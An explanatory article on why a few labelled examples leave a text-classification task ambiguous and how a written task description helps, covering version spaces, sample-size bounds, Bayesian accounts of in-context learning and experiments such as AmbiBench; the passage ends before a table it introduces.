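# Why a few labelled examples do not settle a text-classification task, and what a task description adds

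## The problem, shown on three short reviews

Text classification means sorting texts into categories chosen in advance, such as spam and legitimate mail, or complaint and praise. To build a program that does this (a classifier), people usually start with examples already labelled with the right category, and a learning algorithm looks for a rule that reproduces the labels. People normally use thousands of examples. Because labelling is slow and costs money, few-shot learning uses far fewer, typically between one and a few dozen. Several different rules usually fit a set that small, and the labels do not show which one the person who set the task meant. A task description, which is a written statement of what the classifier is to decide, can supply that information.

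*Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) illustrates the problem with three short reviews. The first, "This was the best pizza I've ever had", is labelled A, and the second, "You can get better sushi for half the price", is labelled B. The labels have no meaning of their own. The learner must label the third review, which calls a pizza average and not worth the price. At least three simple rules agree with both known labels.

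| Rule | Best-pizza review (A) | Sushi review (B) | Average-pizza review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text mention a price? | no | yes | yes, so **B** |
| Does the text mention pizza? | yes | no | yes, so **A** |
| Is the opinion positive or negative? | positive | negative | negative, so **B** |

Schick and Schütze call it impossible to infer the right label from these examples alone, because one can justify either answer. Most people would probably still guess B, assuming that labels on reviews record opinions. If the task was about prices, B would be correct, but they would go on to mislabel reviews such as "Superb noodles at a very low price", which gets A under the opinion rule and B under the price rule. Learning the true label of the average-pizza review would not have warned them, since the price rule and the opinion rule agree on it. A label of B there eliminates only the pizza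 rule.

One added sentence settles the answer: "The task is to identify whether the text says anything about prices." The average-pizza review mentions prices, and so does the sushi review, which is labelled B, so the answer is B. The added sentence specifies which property matters, but A and B are arbitrary letters, and the labelled reviews are needed to show that B is the label for texts about prices. The noodle review therefore gets B too, regardless of how much its writer enjoyed the noodles.

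The sentence works because it is specific and describes the right task. "Sort these restaurant reviews" would be accurate but too vague to help, and an instruction left over from another project might be precise but describe the wrong task. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) calls these two properties specificity and reliability, and treats reliability as the probability that a description concerns the right task. Everyday instructions are often not specific enough. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a request for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash, which leaves open both the format and what the table should include. Even with the sentence about prices, two careful readers could disagree about "We got a lot for our money", which names no price.

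### Candidate rules and inductive bias

A candidate rule is any way of assigning labels to texts that agrees with all the labelled examples. The intended rule is the candidate that the person setting the task has in mind. Task ambiguity means that the examples and instructions fit more than one rule. Finn, Xu and Levine (2018) used the term for few-shot learning in *Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*. Their systems first trained on many related tasks to learn what to expect of a new one. They argue that even with the best possible expectations, a few examples may not contain enough information to identify the new task. They therefore built a method that can propose several different classifiers when the examples are ambiguous.

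Most learners still return one answer. Which one depends on their inductive bias, the tendency to prefer some candidate rules over others that fit the examples equally well. People have such biases. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) showed participants two labelled sentences that differed in two features at once, with an instruction that didn't name the feature that counted. Participants generally scored about 50 per cent, which is chance level, but they scored 100 per cent when the feature was negation (whether somebody "may" or "may not" be in a film studio). Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation is especially salient to people, though not to the language models in the study. A bias like this helps when the person setting the task shares it, but if that person meant something less obvious, the learner picks the wrong rule and nothing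 in the labels shows the mistake.

The same problem appears in tasks other than classification. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) uses English verbs whose present and past forms are identical, so a pair such as "put, put" fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word". In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), the intended task was to name a product's maker, but some prompts contained pairs such as "Hwasong-6: North Korea" (Hwasong-6 is a missile), where the answer could equally be a country of origin. Compared with clear pairs such as "Gmail: Google", the ambiguous ones weakened the model's internal signals for the maker task and activated those for the country task, so the competing rule has measurable effects inside the model.

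### How a language model receives a task

The learners in most of this research are pretrained language models, neural networks that have learned from large amounts of text to predict missing words. Given "Best pizza in", such a model assigns a probability to each word in its vocabulary, including "the" and "town". The two main ways of adapting the model to a task differ in where a task description can be included.

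Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Schick (2021), in *Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, describes the usual procedure. The engineer replaces the layer that produces words with a small classifier that produces class 1, class 2 and so on, then trains the whole network on the labelled examples. The classifier starts from random values and its classes are only numbers, and this setup has no place for the sentence about prices. Schick points out that nobody would brief a person by handing over thousands of labelled reviews without explanation, when they could just ask whether the customer thinks the restaurant is good or bad. The alternative is to keep the layer that produces words, append a phrase such as "The restaurant is ___ !" to the review, and compare the probabilities of "good" and "bad" in the gap. Pattern-exploiting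 training, the method that the three reviews are used to motivate, is based on this idea. A fine-tuned model can therefore be given a description too, if somebody writes it into the input.

In-context learning does not change the model's weights. The user puts instructions, labelled examples or both into the prompt, and the model continues the text. Brown and colleagues call the examples in a prompt demonstrations. They typically used 10 to 100 of them with GPT-3, whereas fine-tuning typically uses thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. A prompt with an instruction but no demonstrations is called zero-shot.

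Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) express the role of the task description as a formula in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. A system built for one task estimates p(output | input), the probability of each output given the input. A general system has to estimate p(output | input, task), because the same input can require different outputs under different tasks, as the average-pizza review does. They observe that ordinary language is a flexible way to specify the task.

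### Unclear texts and wrong labels

A label can be uncertain even when the task is clear. Tamkin and colleagues distinguish this from uncertainty about the task, using the example of deciding whom "her" refers to in "the nurse handed the doctor her phone". The sentence does not contain the answer, so explaining the task further would not help. In the pizza case, every review is clear and only the rule is in doubt.

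The formula from Radford and colleagues helps to keep these apart. A learner that has seen some examples, and weighs up the rules they might stand for, would predict as follows:

p(label | text, examples) = Σ p(label | text, rule) × p(rule | examples)

The sum runs over the rules under consideration. An unclear input affects the first factor, because the probability is spread over several labels even when the rule is known. Task ambiguity affects the second, because each rule gives a definite label but the examples do not determine which rule is correct. Either problem can lead a classifier to give 60 per cent to label B, so that figure alone is not enough to tell whether a better description or a better text is needed.

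How unclear an input is may also depend on the reader. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) holds the task fixed and distinguishes the answers that are valid in the world from those a particular model can produce. Two models given the same question may produce different subsets of the valid answers, so the question can have several possible answers for one model but appear to have only one for the other.

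Some real texts do not clearly fit one label, but a task description can still specify which label they should get. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) discusses a pair of sentences for which annotators voted on whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the first sentence, economists have tired of clever analyses and turned to collecting data. In the second, they have tired of both clever analyses and data collection. The votes split 45 per cent for "follows", 17 for "neither" and 38 for "contradicts". The first sentence supports half of the second and contradicts the other half, so an instruction on how to treat half-supported sentences would probably have changed many of those votes.

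A labelling error occurs when the rule is settled and the text is clear, but the annotator records the wrong label. Suppose the task is about prices and someone adds a review of a sandwich that doesn't mention cost. It should be labelled A but is labelled B. The intended price rule now disagrees with one of the three known labels, so strictly it is no longer a candidate. The pizza rule fits all three, because it gives B to any review that doesn't mention pizza. One error hardly matters among thousands of examples, but among three it can rule out the right answer. Finding the error also takes a description, because someone who has only the labels cannot tell a mistake from an unexpected rule.

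### Descriptions as a source of learning

The idea of learning from descriptions is older than today's language models. In *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks*, Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio (2008) considered how a model could handle new classes or tasks with only a description of them and no training data. They experimented with character recognition and drug discovery. In *Importance of Semantic Representation*, Chang, Ratinov and colleagues (2008) applied a similar idea to text and called it "dataless classification". Their program used Wikipedia to represent both the document and the category names as sets of related concepts, then chose the category whose name was closest to the document. On pairs of newsgroups it reached 85.29 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.71 per cent for a classifier trained on ten labelled examples. Chang and colleagues expected category names to fail when a category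 has a very specific definition that differs from the one in general sources such as Wikipedia.

Prompting gave the idea a new form in 2019, when Radford and colleagues showed that a language model could attempt many tasks without task-specific training. Puri and Catanzaro (2019), in *Zero-shot Text Classification With Generative Language Models*, then gave a model the categories as a multiple-choice question. With no labelled examples of the six test tasks, their best model averaged 62.9 per cent, compared with 33.1 for random guessing and 91.9 for a model fine-tuned on those tasks. Schick and Schütze combined descriptions with labelled examples the following year. Prompts now typically describe the task more than they demonstrate it, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

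The case for giving descriptions this place depends on two claims, and three invented reviews cannot establish either. The first is that examples alone leave the task open. This matters in practice only if different rules fit the example sets people really use, those rules disagree on later texts, and the learner's inductive bias often leads it to the wrong one. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing might avoid the wrong rule because it is good at guessing what people usually mean.

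The other claim is that learners use descriptions to close the gap. A rise in accuracy after somebody adds a description is weak evidence for this, because the extra words may help only by showing the answer format or giving the labels familiar names. There is also direct reason to doubt the claim. Nguyen and colleagues gave pretrained language models numerical prediction problems, stating in the prompt how precise and how trustworthy the description was. When the models answered without reasoning first, all of them used a highly specific description far less than an ideal statistical predictor would, though most came close to the ideal with reasoning switched on.

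## Theory: how many rules fit a small set of labels

In machine-learning theory, a learner starts with all the rules it can represent, its hypothesis space, and deletes every rule that gets a labelled example wrong. The remaining rules form the version space, a term from Tom Mitchell, who developed the idea in the late 1970s. In the pizza case, all three rules considered remain because they fit both known labels.

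If a rule can be any way of assigning A or B to each text, three reviews allow 2³ = 8 rules. The two known labels rule out six of them. Of the remaining two, one gives the average-pizza review A and the other gives it B. In general, with m texts, n of them labelled, 2^(m−n) rules fit the labels, and exactly half of those rules give A to any particular unlabelled text. A learner that chooses rules only by whether they agree with the labels can therefore repeat the labels it has, but it cannot predict a new one.

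Mitchell argued in a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, that a learner needs an inductive bias to generalise at all. Riddle (1998) formally defines this bias as any minimal set of assumptions which, added to the examples, makes the learner's classifications follow logically. Even candidate elimination, which keeps the whole version space instead of choosing within it, has a bias, namely the assumption that the hypothesis space contains the intended rule. Some algorithms change their bias as data come in, but the encyclopedia article *Inductive bias* points out that the procedure for changing it must also have a bias.

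The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 quantifies the difficulty. If all possible rules are weighted equally, every learning algorithm has the same average accuracy on texts outside its training set, which is 50 per cent for two labels.

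The theorem is less discouraging in practice, because nearly all of those rules are arbitrary lists of As and Bs that nobody would set as a task. A learner that expects rules about opinions, topics or prices will do much better than chance on the tasks people do set. But this expectation doesn't help the learner choose between the price rule and the opinion rule, since people set both.

### How fast random examples eliminate wrong rules

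Once the hypothesis space is limited, we can calculate how many examples it takes to rule out the wrong rules. Let a be the fraction of texts on which a wrong rule gives the same label as the intended one. If somebody picks n texts at random and labels them correctly, the wrong rule agrees with all n labels with probability aⁿ.

Of 1,000 rules that each mislabel about half of all texts, about one on average (1,000 × 0.5¹⁰) still fits the labels after 10 examples. Rules that agree with the intended one on most texts take far more examples to rule out.

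| Agreement with the intended rule (a) | Chance of surviving 8 examples | Chance of surviving 16 examples | Examples needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.002% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 17% | 3% | 14 |
| 0.95 | 66% | 44% | 59 |
| 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 299 |

These figures are for a single rule. If the hypothesis space contains 1,000 wrong rules with a = 0.95, on average about 440 remain after 16 examples and about 48 after 59.

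A standard result covers the whole hypothesis space at once. Write |H| for the number of rules in it, ε for the error rate one is willing to accept, and δ for the acceptable risk of an unlucky sample. A rule with an error rate above ε agrees with n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them remains is at most |H|e^(−εn). Requiring this to be δ or less and solving for n gives

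n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With 1,000 rules and ε = δ = 0.05, the bound gives 199 examples. That many examples give at least a 95 per cent chance that every rule left in the version space is wrong on no more than 5 per cent of texts. The number of rules has little effect, since a million of them would need only 337 examples. Lowering ε to 0.01 with the original 1,000 rules has a much larger effect, raising the number to 991. The bound has to hold for a learner that might pick any surviving rule, however odd. Few-shot learning works because a learner with a suitable bias can succeed with far fewer examples.

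The guarantee covers only texts from the same source as the training texts, in the same proportions. A rule that differs from the intended one on one text in 1,000 has an 82 per cent chance of fitting all 199 examples, and it still counts as a success under the bound. The difference does harm only if the texts on which the two rules disagree become common or turn out to be the ones that matter most.

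In the extreme case, the sample contains no text on which two rules differ. Suppose every unhappy customer in the training reviews complains about prices and no happy customer mentions them. The price rule and the opinion rule then agree on the whole sample, a equals 1, and a million such labelled reviews would eliminate neither. They would give different labels only to a review like the one of the cheap, superb noodles. The sentence about prices determines the label for such a review, even if nobody has collected one.

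### A description as evidence

A label with two possible values carries at most one bit of information, enough to halve a set of equally likely rules. Identifying one rule among 1,000 takes about ten bits, so it requires at least ten labels, even if each text is chosen to split the remaining rules evenly. A label that all the remaining rules predict adds no information. A sentence can carry far more than one bit because the writer chooses it from an enormous number of possible sentences, and one that names the relevant property can rule out most of the candidates at once.

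Bayes' rule puts the two kinds of evidence on one scale. Suppose the labelled texts are glowing restaurant reviews, all marked A, and angry hotel reviews, all marked B. The task might be sentiment or it might be topic. If the wording of the description does not depend on which examples happen to accompany it, then

new odds of topic = old odds × p(examples | topic) / p(examples | sentiment) × p(description | topic) / p(description | sentiment)

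Suppose the learner initially considers sentiment 20 times as likely as topic. Both rules predict the labels equally well, so the examples have a likelihood ratio of 1 and do not change the odds, however many such reviews there are. A description that is 50 times more likely if topic is meant changes the odds to 50 to 20 in favour of topic, a probability of about 71 per cent. If the learner instead starts at 200 to 1 in favour of sentiment, the same description raises the probability of topic to only 20 per cent, so sentiment remains the better guess.

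If a description names the right one of the two rules 98 times in 100, the ratio is about 50. At 80 times in 100, the ratio falls to 4, and the probability of topic rises to only 17 per cent from starting odds of 20 to 1 against. The ratio therefore depends on the description's reliability, in Nguyen and colleagues' sense of the word. Vagueness also lowers the ratio. "Sort these reviews by what they say" might be twice as likely under topic as under sentiment, which would leave topic at 9 per cent.

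A few examples can do more than a description if someone chooses texts on which the two rules disagree. Suppose one label in 20 is wrong. A correctly labelled review of this kind, such as an angry restaurant review marked A, multiplies the odds of the topic rule by 19. Two of them would raise its probability to about 95 per cent, higher than the description does. But if the rules agree on 95 per cent of texts, only about one in 20 randomly chosen reviews is of this kind, and it takes about 30 random examples to match the description.

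The calculation depends heavily on the learner's prior odds, which the person writing the description usually cannot know. A sentence that settles the task for one model may therefore leave another model using the wrong rule.

### In-context learning as inference over hidden tasks

Bayes' rule describes an ideal learner. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a reason why a language model might approximate one, although nobody trains it to learn from examples. Documents tend to follow a consistent pattern. A Wikipedia biography, for example, often goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model that recognises the pattern predicts the next word better. Xie and colleagues call such a hidden pattern a concept. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the model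 can use the same ability to find the concept the examples share. Its prediction is then a weighted average over concepts, which has the same form as the earlier sum over rules.

Real biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so a prompt made of separate examples is improbable text under any concept, and the jumps act as noise. The main theorem gives a condition for overcoming this noise. It uses the divergence between a wrong concept's predictions and the right concept's, summed over the words of a single example. If this total is larger than the error terms that the jumps introduce, for every wrong concept, the weight of the wrong concepts shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, and predictions approach the best possible. The survival probability aⁿ is a simple case of this process. When two concepts are too similar to meet the condition, the model may never distinguish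 them, but the remaining error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length of each example. The words of the input are evidence as well as the label, so a whole labelled text can carry more than the label's one bit.

Xie and colleagues also generated an artificial language from five concepts and trained small networks on about ten million tokens (word-like units) of it. Accuracy on prompts rose with both the number and the length of the examples. It did not rise when the training documents all came from one concept, or when the prompts used concepts absent from training. The second failure matters for unusual tasks, because the theory assumes the model has already learned the intended concept. Reordering the same four examples also changed accuracy by 10 to 40 per cent, which fits poorly with the Bayesian reading because the order contains no information about the task.

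### Instructions and demonstrations together

The prompts in that analysis contain examples but no instruction. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) add an instruction in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* ("CoT" is chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning). They assume a finite list of tasks, each with some prior probability, and a model that has learned to predict as an ideal Bayesian would. The odds of a wrong task against the intended one are then the product of four ratios, one each for the prior, the instruction, the text to be classified and the examples. Each new example multiplies the last ratio by another factor and leaves the other three unchanged.

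As the number of demonstrations N grows, the distance between the model's prediction and the correct one eventually falls at least as fast as βe^(−αN), where α is the rate at which demonstrations supply evidence. A single misleading instruction increases β but leaves α unchanged, so enough demonstrations overcome it. The guarantee fails if each demonstration comes with a different wrong instruction, because the misleading evidence then grows with N too.

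The theorem assumes what Tong and colleagues call identifiability, meaning that examples from any two tasks can eventually be told apart. Demonstrations that fit two rules equally well violate this assumption. The ratio between the rules stays at 1 and α is zero, so the instruction keeps its full influence at any prompt length. The conclusion that instructions lose influence as examples accumulate therefore does not apply when the examples are ambiguous, which is when a description is most needed.

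In their example, "Japan: Tokyo" and "France: Paris" fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", which give different answers for the United States. Adding "Australia: Sydney" and "Turkey: Istanbul" rules out "name the capital". Thirty pairs like the first two would not distinguish the two rules any better than two pairs do.

Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, express task ambiguity as a number, one minus the probability of the likeliest task given the prompt. "Albert Einstein was" could continue with "German", "a physicist" or "wise", so its ambiguity is high. Without demonstrations, this number enters their bound on the model's error in full. With m demonstrations, the bound multiplies it by roughly (cε)^m. Here c is the largest ratio between the prior probabilities of any two tasks, and ε grows with the ambiguity of the query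 and of the least clear demonstration. (A further factor allows for the influence of earlier examples on later ones.)

The product shrinks only if cε is below 1, which is a demanding condition. If c = 20 and the query has an ambiguity of 0.5, their formula requires each demonstration on its own to leave less than about 2.4 per cent doubt about the task. No review in the pizza case comes close to that. When the threshold is missed, the demonstrations may still help, but the bound guarantees no reduction in ambiguity. Jiao and colleagues offer it as a correction to earlier theory, which implied that demonstrations always reduce ambiguity, contrary to what experimenters often observe. They also assume that the intended task is the likeliest reading of every demonstration taken alone, which excludes learners whose bias favours the wrong rule.

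### A test with ambiguous and identifying demonstrations

Tong and colleagues tested how ambiguous examples affect two Qwen models, with 235 billion and 30 billion parameters. In one task the model named a sport for a country, and in the other it named a person for a company. For each task they wrote ten "identifying" pairs and ten "ambiguous" ones. An identifying sports pair links a country with its distinctive national or traditional sport. In an ambiguous pair the sport has some connection with the country, but several rules could explain it. Each prompt contained two, four or eight pairs of one kind, and both kinds were tested with the same questions.

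| Task and model | Ambiguous, 2 pairs | Ambiguous, 8 pairs | Identifying, 2 pairs | Identifying, 8 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport, 235B | 26.5% | 20.2% | 42.1% | 60.2% |
| Sport, 30B | 12.2% | 16.4% | 17.6% | 55.9% |
| Person, 235B | 71.3% | 64.8% | 94.0% | 84.5% |
| Person, 30B | 73.5% | 82.0% | 90.8% | 99.0% |

The sports results fit the theory well. Adding six identifying pairs raised accuracy by 18 points for the larger model and 38 for the smaller one, while adding six ambiguous pairs lowered the larger model's accuracy by 6 points and raised the smaller model's by 4. The person task fits less well. Identifying pairs always gave higher accuracy than ambiguous ones, but their advantage did not grow with the number of pairs, and the larger model's accuracy fell as more identifying pairs were added, which the theory does not predict. With only ten pairs of each kind, the two sets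 may also differ in something other than ambiguity, such as how well the models' training covered the names.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, reworks much of the earlier one and reports the same figures, so the two papers count as one experiment on this point. The later paper's new theory concerns instructions that pretraining never paired with the intended task, such as "revert" used in the Indian English sense of "reply" with a model that mostly knows the word from programming. When the whole prompt has one such instruction, good demonstrations can still identify the task. The proof needs an assumption about how the model treats the unfamiliar wording, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining data alone cannot determine how the model does this.

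The later paper also contains a cleaner test, in which the amount of evidence is known exactly. The hidden rule is to add, subtract or multiply two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 17. The pair (0, 0) gives 0 under all three rules, but 242 other pairs give a different answer under each, so any one of them identifies the rule. When a quarter of the examples came from those 242, an ideal Bayesian predictor gave the wrong rules a combined probability of 1.2 per cent after 16 examples. Small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) trained on this family of tasks had an error of 29 per cent after the same number. After 64 examples their error was 4.8 per cent, while the ideal predictor's was about one in a hundred million. The transformers improved faster when more of the examples identified the rule, as predicted, but they used the evidence far less efficiently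 than the ideal predictor.

Another of its experiments comes closer to the case where only a description can identify the task. Every demonstration was (0, 0) with the answer 0, so the networks could identify the rule only from the instructions, which were numerical codes rather than sentences. Networks trained on prompts that mixed repeated and distinct instructions responded to the number of distinct instructions in a prompt, not to how often it repeated them. The theory predicts this, because repeating an instruction adds no new evidence. But each additional distinct instruction shifted the log-odds between two rules by only about 0.0003, whereas an ideal predictor would shift them by about 2.6, given the probabilities built into the experiment.

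### Whether real models update this way

Theorems of this kind describe what a model would do if it had learned the statistics of its training text almost perfectly. They cannot show that any existing model has done so. Earlier work assumed that training gets close enough, whereas Jiao and colleagues try to prove it. Their proof uses a one-layer transformer whose width grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power n + 1, where n is the maximum length of a text. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts of up to ten tokens, that is on the order of 10⁵¹.

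Direct evidence on whether language models learn from examples as a Bayesian would is mixed. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes work in which transformers imitated a Bayesian predictor, even on kinds of function absent from their training. But *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that large language models violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data doesn't matter. Under this property, if a model extends a sequence with its own predictions, its probabilities for later items should not drift on average.

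*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) gives a more concrete reason for doubt. Liu, Wan and Liu created 48 artificial rules over inputs with seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and gave models 100 or 200 labelled examples. They checked, partly by exhaustive enumeration, that each set of examples left a single rule in the version space, so an ideal learner would classify every new case correctly. Four instruction-tuned models, all released in 2024 or early 2025, averaged between 67 and 83 per cent, where guessing would give 50. When asked for the rule itself, the models almost never stated it correctly. They typically named nearly all the attributes as relevant, although at most four were.

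Describing part of the rule helped only sometimes. Models given the relevant attributes recovered between 19 and 84 per cent of the rules that joined conditions with "and", but none of those that used "or". Models given both the attributes and their qualifying levels recovered at least 81 per cent of each type. This result gives only limited support for descriptions, because the attributes and levels are the whole rule for these two types, which left the model little to infer.

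In the most informative condition, Liu and colleagues added one wrong level for each relevant attribute to the otherwise correct description. The labelled examples were enough to expose the error, so a learner that used Bayes' rule to combine them with the description, allowing for some chance that the description was faulty, would have corrected it. But recovery fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and rule type. For one model it fell from 100 per cent to 59 per cent on "and" rules, and for another from 81 per cent to zero on "or" rules.

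## Experiments with examples that fit two rules by design

Liu and colleagues gave their models enough examples to identify the rule. In other experiments, researchers deliberately choose labelled examples that fit two rules equally well, then test the learner on texts where the rules disagree. Each answer on these texts agrees with only one of the rules, so the researchers can tell which one the learner followed.

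*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the design with another choice between sentiment and topic. Positive film reviews are labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews are labelled 0. For a positive restaurant review, an answer of 1 fits the sentiment rule and an answer of 0 fits the topic rule.

In symbols, h₁ and h₂ are the two rules, and each gives a text x the label 0 or 1. Every demonstration has a label y with y = h₁(x) = h₂(x), and every test text has h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x). If f(x) is the model's answer, the score for either rule h is

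h-accuracy = (number of test texts with f(x) = h(x)) / (number of test texts)

The scores for the two rules always add up to 100 per cent, because each answer matches exactly one of them. Si and colleagues balance the test texts, so a model that always answers 1 scores 50 per cent for each rule.

A score near 50 per cent is hard to interpret because the model may be switching between the two rules, guessing, or following a third rule that the researchers did not consider. A score near 100 per cent is clearer, but it measures how often the model follows a rule, not how much more probability it gives that rule than the other. A model that gives sentiment only slightly more probability than topic may still answer by sentiment every time. The design also covers only two rules at once, and the researchers must know both in advance, whereas the examples in a real project may fit many rules that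 nobody has listed.

### AmbiBench: people and models on the same prompts

Tamkin and colleagues built AmbiBench, a benchmark of six simple classification tasks, to compare people with the language models of 2020 to 2022. Each task depends on one feature of a sentence, and the features come in three pairs:

- whether the subject is a human or an animal, and whether the location is indoors or outdoors;
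- whether the sentence mentions a religious leader, and whether its pronoun is "he" or "she";
- whether the subject is a proper noun, and whether the sentence contains a negation.

A program fills sentence templates with words from short lists, such as ten animals and ten outdoor locations. Each prompt contains two labelled sentences that differ in both features of a pair, followed by a third sentence that differs from each of them in only one.

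| Sentence | Subject | Location | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hawk is in the canyon | animal | outdoors | X |
| The director is in the museum | human | indoors | Y |
| The hiker is in the meadow | human | outdoors | Y by subject, X by location |

The instruction above the sentences comes in two versions. The informative version names the feature, as in "Output 'X' if the sentence contains an animal and 'Y' otherwise". The redacted version replaces the feature with "[category withheld]". Tamkin and colleagues gave each model 720 prompts with each version. They also recruited people online, showed each person a single prompt and had them type the letter.

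With the redacted instruction, many of the models scored about 50 per cent, as the participants generally did. Several base models scored lower because they often answered with something other than X or Y. A learner that always uses the same default feature would also average 50 per cent, because the two tasks in a pair produce identical prompts when the feature isn't named. For example, a learner that always goes by location would score 100 per cent on the location task and zero on the subject task.

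Participants had a perfect score on negation, but only 51 people saw redacted prompts, so about eight or nine of them faced the negation task. If they had all guessed, the probability of a perfect score would have been below 0.5%, so people probably do default to negation. However, people who always go by negation should also get every proper-noun prompt wrong when the instruction hides the feature.

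### One instruction compared with twenty examples

Participants who received the informative instruction had perfect scores on five of the six tasks. This condition had only 33 people, five or six per task, but the one-sentence instruction was evidently enough for nearly all of them.

To test what examples alone could do, Tamkin and colleagues kept the category hidden and gave participants a sequence of up to twenty sentences in which the two features varied independently. Participants predicted the label for each sentence and then saw the correct one. Each model completed 720 sequences, and 96 people completed one each.

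The benchmark was an ideal Bayesian learner, which performs at chance until the examples identify the rule and is always right after that. The first example shows which letter each rule would use, and each later example has an even chance of ruling one out, so the probability that both rules still fit is 1 in 16 after five examples and only 1 in 512 after ten.

| Learner | Kind | With the informative instruction | With up to 20 examples |
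|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | | perfect on five of six tasks | level with Jurassic-1 Jumbo and curie |
| text-davinci-002 and -003 | instruction-tuned, large | close behind the participants | better than the participants |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo (178 billion parameters) | base | poor | level with the participants |
| davinci (175 billion) | base | poor | below the participants |
| curie (6.7 billion) | base | poor | level with the participants |
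| Instruction-tuned ada, babbage and curie | instruction-tuned, small | poor | below the participants |
| T0++ (11 billion) | fine-tuned on many task instructions | poor | near chance |

People scored nearly perfectly when given the sentence, but well below the ideal when given the examples. This is good evidence that a description is more useful than a moderate number of examples, at least to human readers. Fatigue may have lowered the scores on the long sequences, although most participants needed only four to eight minutes and did not appear to be guessing. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the best models "superhuman" on the basis of these results.

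For the models, using examples and using an instruction were different skills. Jurassic-1 Jumbo matched the participants on examples but did poorly when a sentence stated the task. The base model curie learned more from examples than davinci, which is 26 times larger. Instruction tuning greatly improved davinci on examples and made curie worse. Only large, instruction-tuned models did well with both examples and instructions, and even they fell well short of the ideal learner on examples. Tamkin and colleagues report in the published version of the paper that Flan-T5, another instruction-tuned model, also did worse than the participants on examples.

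The informative instruction specifies which letter goes with which value, so a learner could ignore the two labelled sentences. The poor scores therefore reflect failures to follow a plain one-line instruction. The instruction was also easy to write, since nobody needs a definition of "animal" or "outdoor location". Tamkin and colleagues deliberately chose features like these and left out properties such as punctuation and capital letters, which people might find much easier to pick out than models do.

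Models that did a task well could not always describe it. After the twenty examples, Tamkin and colleagues asked text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 to name the withheld category. The models sometimes succeeded, especially for religious leaders and proper nouns, but struggled with the other features. Asking such a model which rule it had learned was therefore not a reliable check.

Tamkin and colleagues also tested a more practical case in which the ambiguity arises by accident. An employee wants a model to write commands that create storage folders on Amazon's cloud service, and gives it two examples. Both examples have a Japanese name and a server region in Japan. When the next request was for someone with a name from elsewhere, text-davinci-002 sometimes kept the Japanese region and sometimes chose another. It changed the region far more often for White American names than for Indian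 or Greek ones. Adding one example with a name of a given origin almost eliminated the problem for other names of that origin. A sentence stating which region to use would presumably have covered names of every origin, but they did not test this.

### Training on ambiguous prompts

OpenAI had trained its instruction-tuned models to follow instructions, so their skill at learning from ambiguous examples surprised Tamkin and colleagues. They knew that some training prompts contained both an instruction and a few examples. If some of those instructions were unclear, the models may have learned to get the missing information from the examples.

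They tested the idea by fine-tuning davinci on 272 prompts, 68 from each of four of the six tasks, each with 4 to 20 labelled sentences. They then tested the model on 240 prompts from the other two tasks, whose features it had not seen in fine-tuning, and repeated this with each of the three pairs of tasks held out. A control version of the training data used the same kinds of sentence but varied only one feature within a prompt. For example, the subjects might include both humans and animals while every location was indoors, so location could not explain the labels.

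Training on ambiguous prompts closed the whole gap between davinci and text-davinci-002, and over the first eight examples the fine-tuned model appeared to do better. The control training brought no improvement. Since the two training sets had the same format, letters and vocabulary, the comparison is convincing evidence that the model improved because it practised choosing between two features that could both matter.

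The held-out tasks still closely resembled the training tasks. Both used short templated sentences with two features and the labels X and Y, so the experiment doesn't show that the skill would carry over to real reviews or to tasks with dozens of possible rules. The model was trained to use disambiguating examples, so the experiment also doesn't show whether similar training would make a model better at using a description.

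### Which rule models follow on real texts

AmbiBench pairs features that, apart from negation, a reader has little reason to rank. Si and colleagues instead used four existing datasets and paired the task each was made for, which they call the default feature, with another property such as length, source or punctuation. The default feature is sentiment for reviews from the film site IMDb and the business site Yelp, and toxicity for online comments. For pairs of sentences it is entailment (whether the second sentence follows from the first), and for passages with yes/no questions it is the correct answer.

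Each prompt contained 16 ambiguous demonstrations, eight labelled 1 and eight labelled 0. Si and colleagues tested each pair of rules on 1,200 texts, using three sets of demonstrations, and averaged the results. They ran two versions of GPT-3 in January 2023, the base model davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. The table shows the share of answers that followed the default feature when nothing in the prompt pointed to either rule.

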